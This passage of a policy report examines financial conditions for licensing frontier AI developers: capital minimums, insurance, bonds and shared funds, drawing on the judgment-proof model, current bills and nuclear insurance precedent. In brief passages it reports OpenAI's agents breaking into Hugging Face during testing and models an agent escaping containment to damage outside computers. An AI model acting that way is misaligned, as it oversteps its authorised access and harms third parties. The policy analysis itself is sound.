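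The entity-based proposal gives examples of duties that range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, but none involve capital or insurance. Licensing the developer rather than each model suits financial conditions even better than it suits those duties. If an authority licensed each model separately, a developer with six models could use the same $1 billion reserve to qualify for all six licences. If the authority prohibited this, the developer would have to hold six reserves against accidents that are unlikely to happen together.

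A developer could try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and that with so few firms near the frontier, such a split would be obvious. A spending threshold would also miss most of the developers concerned if many could cheaply build a model that helped people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

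They also discuss mixed designs, in which a model's training computation triggers duties that apply to the whole company. A training licence could instead apply the financial conditions to developers that plan to spend more than $1 billion, and use planned computation to decide which runs need a safety review. The foreign developer and the university in the table would then face safety rules without a capital requirement. That is a gap if their models can do great damage, but a high capital minimum would probably stop the university's work without producing much money for victims.

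### What current laws and bills require

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the closest connection to financial supervision. Its section *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The statement goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also licenses the state's banks and insurers.

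The section contains no test that a developer could fail, although the requirement looks like a licence. The statement gives names, addresses, contacts and owners. A private company must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, while a listed company need name only owners of 50 percent or more. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, probably has no owner to name. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

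The fees also differ from a financial condition, because the department uses them to divide the cost of running the scheme among the large developers, and none of the money goes to victims or is held in reserve. The section doesn't specify whether the shares depend on size. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company in the top tier.

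New York's choice of authority may still prove useful. The law firm Jones Walker notes that California gave the same job to its Office of Emergency Services, and that New York's department has a reputation for aggressive enforcement on cybersecurity. If New York's legislature added a capital or insurance test, it could attach the test to an existing filing and assign it to officials who already supervise such tests for insurers, while California would have to find that expertise outside its Office of Emergency Services.

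Otherwise the two laws are much alike, with identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Like them, Illinois's SB 315, a related frontier safety statute, sets no known condition on a developer's capital, funding or insurance. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. A capital requirement would be a much bigger step than any states have taken so far.

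The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the FRONTIER Act's duties by tier. All frontier developers would have to publish a report when they deploy a new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce and pay for an annual independent audit. Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess them continuously. Unlike the developers, these organisations would need a licence, and they would have to disclose their funding sources to prove their independence from the AI industry. Evaluators' finances would therefore receive more scrutiny under the bill than developers' finances.

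The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewal possible on fresh findings. The developer might therefore lose its income from the model for 135 days before the first renewal. The bill does not require a developer to be able to survive that loss.

Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in rules that it can already meet, has written a bill based on its June framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each covered developer. Only the department could seek to block a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and the expected harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. The summary mentions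 no financial condition. Under Anthropic's framework, compliance should not give developers immunity from claims under state law, which would preserve victims' right to sue but would not ensure that a developer could pay them.

### Which body would grant the licence

A federal licence would need an act of Congress, because the executive branch has declined to create one. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes the June 2026 order, which states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The order set up voluntary testing before release instead. CEI, a free-market think tank, praised the rejection of licensing in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, but worried that officials would still decide which models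 were "frontier" and which companies were "trusted partners". The disclaimer limits what officials can claim to be doing under the order, but it does not bind Congress or forbid the states to license developers.

The following month Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers voluntarily share models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, whatever their country of origin and whether or not their weights were public.

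Demis Hassabis's proposed global AI watchdog would decide which models were frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of tests. This avoids the problems with counting computation, but nobody knows a model's scores before training it, so a regulator couldn't use them to decide who needs a training licence. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of 2026. The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing.

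The proposal copies FINRA's funding and structure but leaves out its financial rules. American brokers must keep a minimum amount of net capital (roughly, liquid assets minus debts), and FINRA checks this when a broker applies to join and throughout its membership. The basic minimum ranges from $5,000 for some brokers that never handle customers' money to $250,000 for those that hold it. A body that followed FINRA's financial rules too would check that developers could pay their debts, in addition to assessing the danger of their models.

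The usual objection is to industry funding. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare it with the funding of credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost public trust in 2008. They want non-industry money to pay for writing the standards, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. Industry influence could also make financial conditions stricter. Established developers that helped set a capital minimum might prefer a high one, because they could meet it and newer rivals could not.

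Other heads of AI companies favour different models. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block a release from the start, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman wants an international forum led by the United States. Neither body would be an obvious choice to assess a company's finances. One solution is for an AI agency to judge safety and a financial supervisor to certify finances. New American banks already need separate approvals for their charter and their deposit insurance. Splitting the decision would slow the process, and each authority may wrongly assume that the other is watching a problem.

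The November 2026 elections made federal legislation more likely but did not settle its form. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities take office in January 2027 and are too small to override a presidential veto. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would reportedly override only state laws weaker than the federal one and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

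Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists plans for new federal AI agencies and bills that would make developers liable when their agents hack into computers. The liability bills would make financial conditions more useful by adding to the claims a developer might have to pay. The document does not describe any of these proposals as including a capital or insurance test.

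States may act sooner, because Democrats also gained governorships and took full control of six more state governments. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on frontier safety reports, outside audits and incident reporting. It does not mention capital or insurance, so a state could argue that it was still free to require them. A developer might answer that a requirement to insure against catastrophic risk is in effect a safety rule, and the courts would have to decide.

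### The objection that newcomers would be shut out

Any fixed requirement costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. A rule that each developer keep $100 million in liquid assets would tie up less than 0.1 percent of the cash Anthropic held in June 2026, but a quarter of the money of a start-up that has raised $400 million. The start-up could otherwise spend that money on chips and researchers. Axios similarly argues that certification in general is harder for start-ups, which lack the lawyers and government contacts that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have.

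A capital minimum could be harder to meet for a developer that rents its chips than for one that buys them. Accountants usually treat the rent for a training run as an expense, so a start-up that spent $300 million of its $400 million in capital on a run would have only about $100 million left, even if the model was excellent. A developer that bought its chips would record much of its spending as an asset.

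Supporters of financial conditions can answer that a high enough threshold spares almost everyone. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a $1 billion spending test would leave start-ups and small technology companies alone and reduce the pressure towards concentration. The test in Anthropic's framework would also spare most of these companies. Any such threshold still creates a cliff, because one more dollar of spending could bring a developer under the whole set of requirements.

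Tiered requirements would reduce the jump in obligations at the licensing threshold. The FRONTIER Act tiers safety duties, and the brokers' capital rule tiers capital requirements. But the damage a model can do has little to do with its developer's revenue, so tiers based on size would require the least from the developers with the fewest assets to pay victims. Tiers based on what the model can do and how many people can use it would fit the risk better, although before training the authority could only estimate both.

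Parent guarantees would help a laboratory inside a large group. If the laboratory has net assets of $10 million and owes victims $25 million, a parent that has guaranteed its debts pays the missing $15 million. The group need not move any cash until then, and the guarantee closes the gap that affiliate rules leave open. A stand-alone start-up has no parent, so it might seek a guarantee from a company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon in return for a large stake. The condition would then increase the concentration that critics fear.

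Britain introduced restricted licences in response to a similar complaint about banks. Since 2013 the UK authorities have been able to authorise a new bank with a restriction, usually a £50,000 limit on its total deposits. The bank then has about a year to raise the rest of its capital, hire staff and finish its computer systems before the authorities lift the limit. Investors are more willing to fund a bank once it has a licence. Monzo and Starling both began this way in 2016. Bank North, a Manchester lender, received a restricted licence in 2021, failed to raise enough money and announced its closure in 2022. Because it held so few deposits, its failure put hardly any savers at risk.

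A restricted training licence could let a new developer start a run with part of its capital and insurance in place, provided it kept the weights private and sold no access until it had the rest. A successful run might attract the missing money. But an unreleased model can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, whereas a bank with £50,000 of deposits can hurt very few people. The authority could therefore postpone the conditions that protect customers, but it would need to insist from the first day on secure testing and some cover for harm to outsiders.

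## Setting a minimum of capital against harm to others

A rule requiring developers to hold cover for harm to outsiders must specify an amount. Capital is the simplest kind of cover, and the main economic argument for requiring it is the judgment-proof problem. Economists have a model of this problem that can be used to estimate roughly how much difference a given amount of capital could make.

### The judgment-proof model

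Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. The person can't lose more than $30,000, so a $100,000 accident is no worse for them than a $30,000 one. Shavell expects firms in this position to make two mistakes. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the company would lose at most $100 million. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

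In the model, x is what a firm spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, h is the harm an accident would do, and y is what the firm has to lose. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society bears both the cost of care and the harm, so the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes minimises the same sum. If y is smaller than h, the firm can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y instead.

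Suppose, using invented figures, that if a developer spends x billion dollars on care, its chance of an accident is p(x) = 0.1·e^(−x/10). A developer that spends nothing has a 10 percent chance of an accident, and every $10 billion it spends cuts the remaining chance by about 63 percent. An accident would do $1 trillion of harm.

An extra dollar of care is worth spending as long as it reduces expected harm by more than a dollar. After a developer has spent x billion dollars, the next dollar reduces expected harm by 10·e^(−x/10) dollars, which falls to one dollar when x is 23.0. A developer that could pay the full $1 trillion would therefore spend $23.0 billion and leave a 1 percent risk. If a developer has only $200 billion at stake, an extra dollar of care saves 2·e^(−x/10) dollars of its own money, so it stops at $6.9 billion and leaves a 5 percent risk. A developer with $100 billion or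 less at stake spends nothing, because even the first dollar saves it no more than a dollar.

| Developer's money at stake ($bn) | Spending on care ($bn) | Chance of accident | Expected harm ($bn) | Care plus expected harm ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or less | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 5% | 50 | 56.9 |
| 500 | 16.1 | 2% | 20 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 or more | 23.0 | 1% | 10 | 33.0 |

In the model, a poorly funded developer would also start projects it shouldn't. A developer with 100 at stake expects to lose only 10 through accidents, so it will go ahead with a project worth 50. The project costs society 100 in expected harm, so society loses 50 overall. A developer with 1,000 at stake could run the same project at a total cost of 33 and leave society better off by 17.

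For a company with debts, the money at stake is its capital rather than its total assets. The example also assumes that spending on care doesn't change the money at stake. In practice, a developer pays for care with money that victims could otherwise claim, which makes care slightly cheaper for it. Accounting for this raises the spending of the developer with 200 only from 6.9 to 7.1, and the correction is generally small when accidents are rare.

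The liability rule matters more. The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. If courts required $23.0 billion of care, a developer with about $370 billion at stake would spend that much, because it would cost less than spending less on care and risking everything it had. A regulator could then get the same care with a capital requirement of roughly $370 billion, instead of the $1 trillion needed under strict liability. But courts would have to know how much care was enough, and there is little agreement on that for frontier AI.

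### What a minimum does to those it excludes

In the table, developers with more at stake are more careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines a capital minimum when the authority can see what each party owns but not how careful it is or how much its activity is worth. The rule keeps out the parties with the least to lose, who would have been the least careful. It doesn't make the parties it admits more careful, because their assets are the same as before.

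A capital minimum also shuts out some worthwhile projects. If the authority in the example sets the minimum at 500, it turns away a developer with 200. If that developer's project was worth 50, society is better off by 6.9, because care and expected harm would have come to 56.9. If the project was worth 60, society loses 3.1. The authority can't tell which case it is dealing with. In his 1986 paper, Shavell called minimum asset rules "undiscriminating" for a similar reason. A chemical plant might do millions of dollars of damage in the worst case but have expected losses of only $100,000, and a $2 million asset requirement would exclude operators who could easily have paid the $100,000.

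The best minimum in the 2005 model is always lower than the harm. A developer with 990 at stake against harm of 1,000 has nearly perfect incentives to take care, so admitting it does almost no damage, while excluding it might lose a valuable project. The model supports having a minimum only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care, which is 100 in the example.

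People who expect enormous benefits from AI could use this condition to argue against any minimum, but the relevant gain is only what an excluded start-up's model would have added to other developers' models. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic quotes an estimate of $22.5 trillion for AI's cumulative economic impact through 2031 and considers it probably too low. Most of the benefits would probably come from other developers' models anyway, because a minimum would exclude only the developers with the least capital.

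Unlike the people in Shavell's model, a company can respond to a minimum by raising money. Shavell cites work by the economist Rohan Pitchford in which such rules lead owners to put in more capital, which leads firms to take more care. This is probably more realistic for AI developers with willing investors. Suppose, though, that each extra dollar of capital costs the owners one cent over the life of the project. Adding this cost to the last column of the table gives a total of 41.1 at a minimum of 500 and 43.0 at a minimum of 1,000. The lowest total, 40.6, comes at a minimum of about 620. Most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred billion, and covering the full harm costs more than it saves.

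Shavell thinks that financial requirements tend to be undesirable where the people at risk are the firm's customers, because customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product. This is a reason to base a developer's minimum on third-party harm alone. He also thinks such rules are easier to justify by the care they encourage than by the money they leave for victims. In one American survey he cites, only 42 percent of what defendants paid in damages cases reached the victims, and much of the rest went to lawyers.

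Firms may also put assets out of victims' reach, for example by pledging them to lenders. Some economists have therefore suggested ranking accident victims ahead of secured lenders in a bankruptcy, or ahead of any borrowing that exceeds an agreed limit. Lenders would then have their own reason to check how safe a developer was. Without such a change, a capital minimum should count only assets that nobody else has first claim on.

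### Whether today's developers could pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply the idea to AI companies. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund the paper. He reports strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that firms with little to lose take less care. Nobody knows how large a claim against an AI developer might be, so he asked whether each developer could pay $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company.

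Using figures from mid-2025, he found it extremely unlikely that a claim of this size would exceed what Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon could pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not pay. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because their ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money after an accident. He thought xAI was more likely to be able to pay, because Elon Musk backed it and it controlled a very large computing centre. He expected the start-ups to end up "very judgment-proof or not at all".

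Anthropic has since moved a long way towards the second outcome. Trout put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion and its value at about $60 billion. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. If it earned nothing and paid the $70.7 billion of commitments due over the following year, it would have $61 billion left before wages and other costs, enough for three claims of $20 billion. Its share sales in November added about $105 billion.

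Anthropic's liquid assets, however, would cover less than a quarter of a $1 trillion claim. They would total about $237 billion, counting the money from the share sales. The company's market value exceeds the claim, but victims can't collect it. Market value is investors' estimate of future profits, and the developer can use it only by selling new shares. The offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on the shares in issue, or $1.5 trillion with employees' share awards and similar rights included. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, put the value at around $2 trillion on the first day of trading.

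Suppose a developer has 200 in cash and a business that investors value at 1,000, and a court awards victims 500. If the accident halves the value of the business, the company is still worth 700 before paying the claim, so it can raise the missing 300 by selling new shares. If the accident leads to a ban and the business is worth only 100, the company is worth 300 and owes 500. Nobody would buy new shares, because the money would go to the victims. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, where the event that makes a promise fall due also reduces the value of the asset backing it.

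A licensing authority should therefore calculate what victims could collect as liquid assets minus the bills that will use them up, leaving out market value. Some of those bills are uncertain. For example, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still use the 90-day exit clause in its SpaceX deal, starting in 2027.

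Market value does affect incentives, though. The owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose most of it in a disaster, whether or not a court ordered them to pay, so in the model the company's y may already be larger than the harm. Trout similarly criticises the standard model for ignoring future profits. He concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem, and blames other causes, including a race for market share. He expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion.

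This is probably right about the largest developers. It is less convincing for a start-up that is running out of money, because its owners have little left to lose. A capital minimum would make the most difference for firms like that.

### Revenue, a loss scenario or the size of the run

One way an authority could set the amount is as a percentage of revenue. A former investment-bank trader who now researches explainable AI (ways to show why a model produced an answer) has proposed a version of this on an online forum. He compares today's developers with bank trading desks before 2008, when risk managers had too little say. Under his scheme, a developer would hold a reserve against its revenue from tokens, at a rate that depended on how far independent researchers could verify what its models did. His rates are only illustrative. The last column below applies them to Anthropic's revenue of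 $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

| Type of model | Reserve as a share of token revenue | Amount on $16.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, with more than 80 percent of outputs formally verified | 1–3% | $0.2–0.5 billion |
| General frontier model that has passed standard tests and outside attempts to break it | 5–10% | $0.8–1.6 billion |
| Highly capable and able to act on its own, with reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $3.3–5.7 billion |

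The proposal is attractive because a developer could lower its rate by making its models easier to check. Investors would expect the reserve to reduce future earnings, so safety research that lowered the rate would raise the company's value. The proposal is less clear about what the reserve is. Its author calls it capital but describes banks placing it at the central bank, so it is closer to liquid assets.

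Applying the verification test to a general-purpose model would also be hard. A computer can prove that a short program sorts a list correctly, but there is no comparable proof that an essay or business advice is safe. An accident could come from outputs that nobody had verified.

The bigger weakness is the use of revenue, because the size of the reserve depends heavily on the period chosen when a company grows as fast as Anthropic. At the top rates, the reserve would be $3.3 billion to $5.7 billion on six months of revenue, but about $14 billion to $24 billion on the third quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Banks use a three-year average when they calculate capital for operational risk. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, an average of less than $1.7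 billion. If dollars are treated as euros, the bank formula would require about $0.2 billion on that average and about $11 billion on the third quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

Another option is to base the minimum on a loss scenario. The authority describes a serious but plausible accident, estimates the damages a court might award, and requires developers to be able to pay them. Past incidents give some idea of scale. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and one estimate put the losses of large American companies at $5.4 billion. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP about $65 billion.

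The scenario closest to recent events is an agent that escapes during testing and damages other organisations' computers. Suppose it affects 20,000 organisations, each loses $500,000, and courts hold the developer responsible for half of the losses. The developer would owe $5 billion. If it were still responsible for half, it would owe $0.25 billion if 5,000 organisations each lost $100,000, and $100 billion if 80,000 each lost $2.5 million. None of these assumptions is absurd, so the result depends heavily on who chooses them. The authority would need to publish its reasoning and accept challenges to it.

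The third option is to base the minimum on the size of the training run, for example by requiring $1 billion of capital for every 10^26 operations. This suits a training licence because the authority would know the planned size before the run started. The table applies all three methods to the five imaginary developers used earlier to compare licensing thresholds. It assumes that the authority uses the $5 billion scenario for every developer except the university, whose weaker model gets a $1 billion scenario.

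| Developer | 20% of revenue ($bn) | Size of run ($bn) | Loss scenario ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone laboratory | 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| Division of a large group | 40 | 3 | 5 |
| Start-up without sales | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Foreign open-weight developer | 0.04 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Private university | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The revenue method requires no capital from the start-up, the developer most likely to be unable to pay, and $40 billion from the large group, which could pay most easily. Counting only revenue from tokens would exclude the university's hospital fees, but it would also exclude most of the large group's income if the group used its models mainly in its own products. The run-size method avoids these results and is hard to manipulate in the short term. Its weakness, shared by every rule based on computation, is that a smaller run can produce a more dangerous model. It also ignores how many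 copies of the model are running.

The loss scenario is the best basis of the three because it starts from the harm the money is meant to cover and applies to developers without sales. It is also the hardest on newcomers. The start-up spends $1.5 billion a year, so a $5 billion minimum would tie up more than three years of its budget. That is a reason to count insurance towards the minimum and to start nearer $1 billion, the level at which several state laws already define a catastrophe. A $1 billion minimum would give a developer reason to take full care against accidents up to that size, but the judgment-proof problem would remain for larger ones.

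### Why there is no one-in-200-year figure for AI

Nobody can yet calculate a one-in-200-year loss for frontier AI, so an authority cannot base the minimum on one, even if it would prefer to copy the EU's Solvency II rules for insurers.

The first difficulty is that developers' record is too short to estimate the risk well. As a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by n. Suppose ten developers had each trained frontier models for four years without causing $1 billion of damage to outsiders. After those 40 developer-years, the annual risk for each developer could still be as high as 7.5 percent, which is 15 times the one-in-200 level of 0.5 percent. Showing that the risk was below 0.5 percent would take 600 developer-years without such damage, or 60 years for the ten developers. The calculation also assumes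 that each year resembles the others. The chatbots of 2023 could not have broken into Hugging Face, so their accident-free years are weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

The second difficulty is the size of the loss. Even if experts agreed that an AI accident costing at least $1 billion would happen once in ten years, they would have to assume how quickly larger accidents become rarer to estimate the one-in-200-year loss. If accidents become half as frequent each time the loss doubles, the one-in-200-year loss is $20 billion. If they become a quarter as frequent, it is $4.5 billion, and if they become only about 30 percent less frequent, it is $400 billion. Insurers can base this assumption on records of many storms, but there is no comparable set of AI accidents.

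Expert opinion can't fill the gap because, as Trout notes, AI researchers have little consensus about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. He did not define that outcome precisely enough to estimate the losses. But if the 25 percent were spread evenly over 20 years, it would come to about 1.4 percent a year, nearly three times the one-in-200 level. On that estimate, a rule modelled on Solvency II would require enough capital to cover the catastrophe, and no company could comply. A loss scenario is a cruder basis for the minimum than a probability, but the authority can openly present the scenario as its own choice.

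### Harm that money cannot repair

An opinion article published by Common Dreams in October 2026 argued against relying on financial protection. Its author says the state grants shareholders limited liability on the understanding that someone will insure against, regulate or compensate for the harm companies do. When a chemical plant explodes, the law can draw on insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds. He argues that these all assume the harm can be paid for afterwards, which is not true of an existential catastrophe. For that, he says, only regulation in advance would work, including independent testing and a legal power to stop the activity. His proposed licence would still require insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms".

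In the judgment-proof model, capital helps even when it can't cover the full harm, because a developer with more to lose takes more care. In the first table, a developer with 500 at stake could pay for only half of the harm, but it spends enough on care to cut the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 2 percent. Trout adds that the causes of an existential disaster probably overlap with the causes of smaller ones, so a developer that works to avoid a $20 billion accident should also make the worst outcomes less likely.

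This reply holds when the harm is not much larger than the developer's stake, but it weakens as the harm grows. Mint puts the world's annual output at $118 trillion. If an accident in the example destroyed that much, the right amount to spend on care would be about $71 billion, which would leave a risk of less than one in 10,000. A developer with $1 trillion at stake would still spend only $23 billion and leave a risk of one in 100. No company could hold enough capital to close that gap. Capital adds no direct deterrent against human extinction, because anyone not deterred by the prospect of dying will not be deterred by also losing the company's reserve.

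The reply also assumes that developers judge the risk correctly. Suppose the developer with $1 trillion at stake believes that accidents are ten times less likely than they are. In the example, it would then spend nothing on care and run the full 10 percent risk. More capital does little to correct such overconfidence, which Trout thinks is common in an industry of young, venture-backed companies.

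Competition can have the same effect. Suppose that an accident would destroy a developer's $1 trillion business, and that the developer can reach the market sooner by cutting its spending on care from $23.0 billion to $6.9 billion, which raises the accident risk from 1 percent to 5 percent. After the saving, the cut has an expected cost of about $24 billion. But if being early makes the developer 5 percentage points more likely to keep its market, it gains an expected $50 billion and comes out $26 billion ahead. Because the accident risk rises by 4 percentage points, requiring the developer to hold another $20 billion in capital would add only $0.8 billion to the expected cost of the cut, and even $80 billion would add only $3.2 billion. This supports Trout's guess about how Altman and Musk would react, at least while the prize for being early is so large. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's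 filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own.

Another weakness is that the people who make the decisions may not bear the losses. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a single special share. Mint reports that each can sell or give away up to 98 percent of the ordinary shares they held at the listing before losing their say over the special share. Most of the capital comes from outside investors, who cannot outvote them. The founders may care about safety for other reasons. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promises to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and says the listing has made it easier to do the right thing. A capital rule can't enforce that promise, and its effect on the founders would shrink as they sold their shares.

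The Common Dreams article proposes dealing with this by making executives and directors personally liable if they certify a model as safe without due care or override safety findings, and by preventing the company and its insurers from paying on their behalf. Shavell also mentioned criminal penalties as a way to influence people who would take too little care if only their assets were at risk, but warned that they are costly for society to impose. He thought a combination of methods would probably work best, since each has flaws. Direct safety rules, for example, can require care regardless of a firm's assets, but a firm that follows them still doesn't pay for the harm its activity is expected to cause.

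For a training licence, this suggests setting the capital minimum to cover harms that a court could put a price on, which probably means between $1 billion and the low tens of billions. The authority should not relax safety conditions for a developer that meets the minimum, because a large developer could hold the money and still have good commercial reasons to risk harm that nobody could pay for.

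## Requiring insurance, a bond or a shared fund

A developer that meets a $10 billion requirement with its own capital cannot spend that money on chips or research. If it buys insurance instead, it pays a yearly premium and someone else's capital is available to compensate victims. The insurer loses money if the developer causes an accident, so it has a reason to inspect the developer's safety work, and it can raise the premium or refuse cover if the work is poor. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares this with American car insurance, where insurers fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Insurers want accurate ratings because they pay the claims. The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act would not have this incentive, since they would not pay for an accident at a developer they had approved.

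A bond differs from insurance because the company that issues it, called a surety, claims the money back from the developer after paying, so the surety bears the loss only if the developer can't repay it. Sureties usually want collateral or evidence that the developer is financially sound. American coal companies must post bonds for restoring land before they start surface mining, but some states let large companies rely on their own balance sheets instead. When Alpha, Arch and Peabody went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion of these "self-bonds" between them. A licensing authority that accepted a developer's own promise as a bond would take the same risk that the developer goes bankrupt and can't pay.

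A government can also run a fund that pays victims. The United States has one for oil spills, financed mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout thinks funds like this do the least for safety, because a careful oil company pays the same tax per barrel as a careless one. He considers them reasonable only alongside strict safety rules.

### When insurance makes a developer more careful

Shavell's 2005 paper found that compulsory insurance makes customers more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and can make them less careful if insurers can't. The imaginary developer from the judgment-proof example, which has $200 billion at stake and could cause $1 trillion of harm, shows why. Suppose an insurer with unlimited funds covers the developer and charges a premium equal to the loss it expects, and the developer pays the premium out of revenue.

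| Arrangement | Spending on care ($bn) | Chance of accident | Premium ($bn) | Paid to victims after an accident ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 6.9 | 5% | None | 200 |
| Full cover, insurer can observe care | 23.0 | 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Full cover, insurer can't observe care | 0 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Developer pays the first 200, insurer can't observe care | 6.9 | 5% | 40 | 1,000 |

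If the insurer can observe the developer's precautions, each one that reduces the expected harm reduces the premium by the same amount, so the developer spends $23.0 billion on them, the best amount for society. If it can't, the premium doesn't depend on precautions, and the developer saves money by taking none. The insurer expects this and charges $100 billion. Compared with having no insurance, victims are better off if an accident happens, but an accident is twice as likely.

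Even that badly informed insurer can discourage projects that aren't worth their risk, even if it doesn't make the remaining projects safer. Without insurance, the developer would go ahead with a project worth $50 billion, although care and expected harm together cost society $56.9 billion. It would not go ahead if it had to pay a $100 billion premium.

The last row adds a deductible, which is the part of each loss that the developer pays before the insurer covers the rest. Because $200 billion of its own money is still at risk, the developer takes as much care as it did uninsured. This only works if the developer still has the $200 billion when the accident happens, so an insurance condition also needs a capital condition.

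Insurers also protect themselves by refusing to pay when a customer was reckless or broke the terms of the policy. This encourages care, but it could leave victims with nothing after the kind of accident the licence is meant to cover. British law on compulsory motor insurance generally makes the insurer pay the injured person and then recover the money from the driver. A training licence could require policies that work the same way.

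### How American nuclear reactors are covered

The main precedent for compulsory cover against a rare disaster is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. Private insurers would cover each reactor for only $60 million, and companies were reluctant to build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them. The government promised another $500 million and limited the industry's liability to the total of $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with money from the reactor operators, and the scheme now has three stages.

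| Stage | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Own cover | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Payments after an accident | The operators of all large reactors, up to $158 million per reactor plus 5 percent if needed for claims and legal costs | $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
| Beyond the cap | Nobody automatically, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation | Whatever Congress votes for |

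The operator buys the first layer from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that share the risk. That layer has cost about $1.3 million a year for a site with one reactor, or roughly 0.3 percent of the cover. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The policies also cover suppliers and contractors, which saves victims from working out whom to sue.

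If claims exceed $500 million, every operator contributes, including those not involved in the accident. Each operator pays at most about $25 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Operators must show in advance that they could pay a year's instalment, for example with a bond, a bank's letter of credit or financial statements showing enough cash flow.

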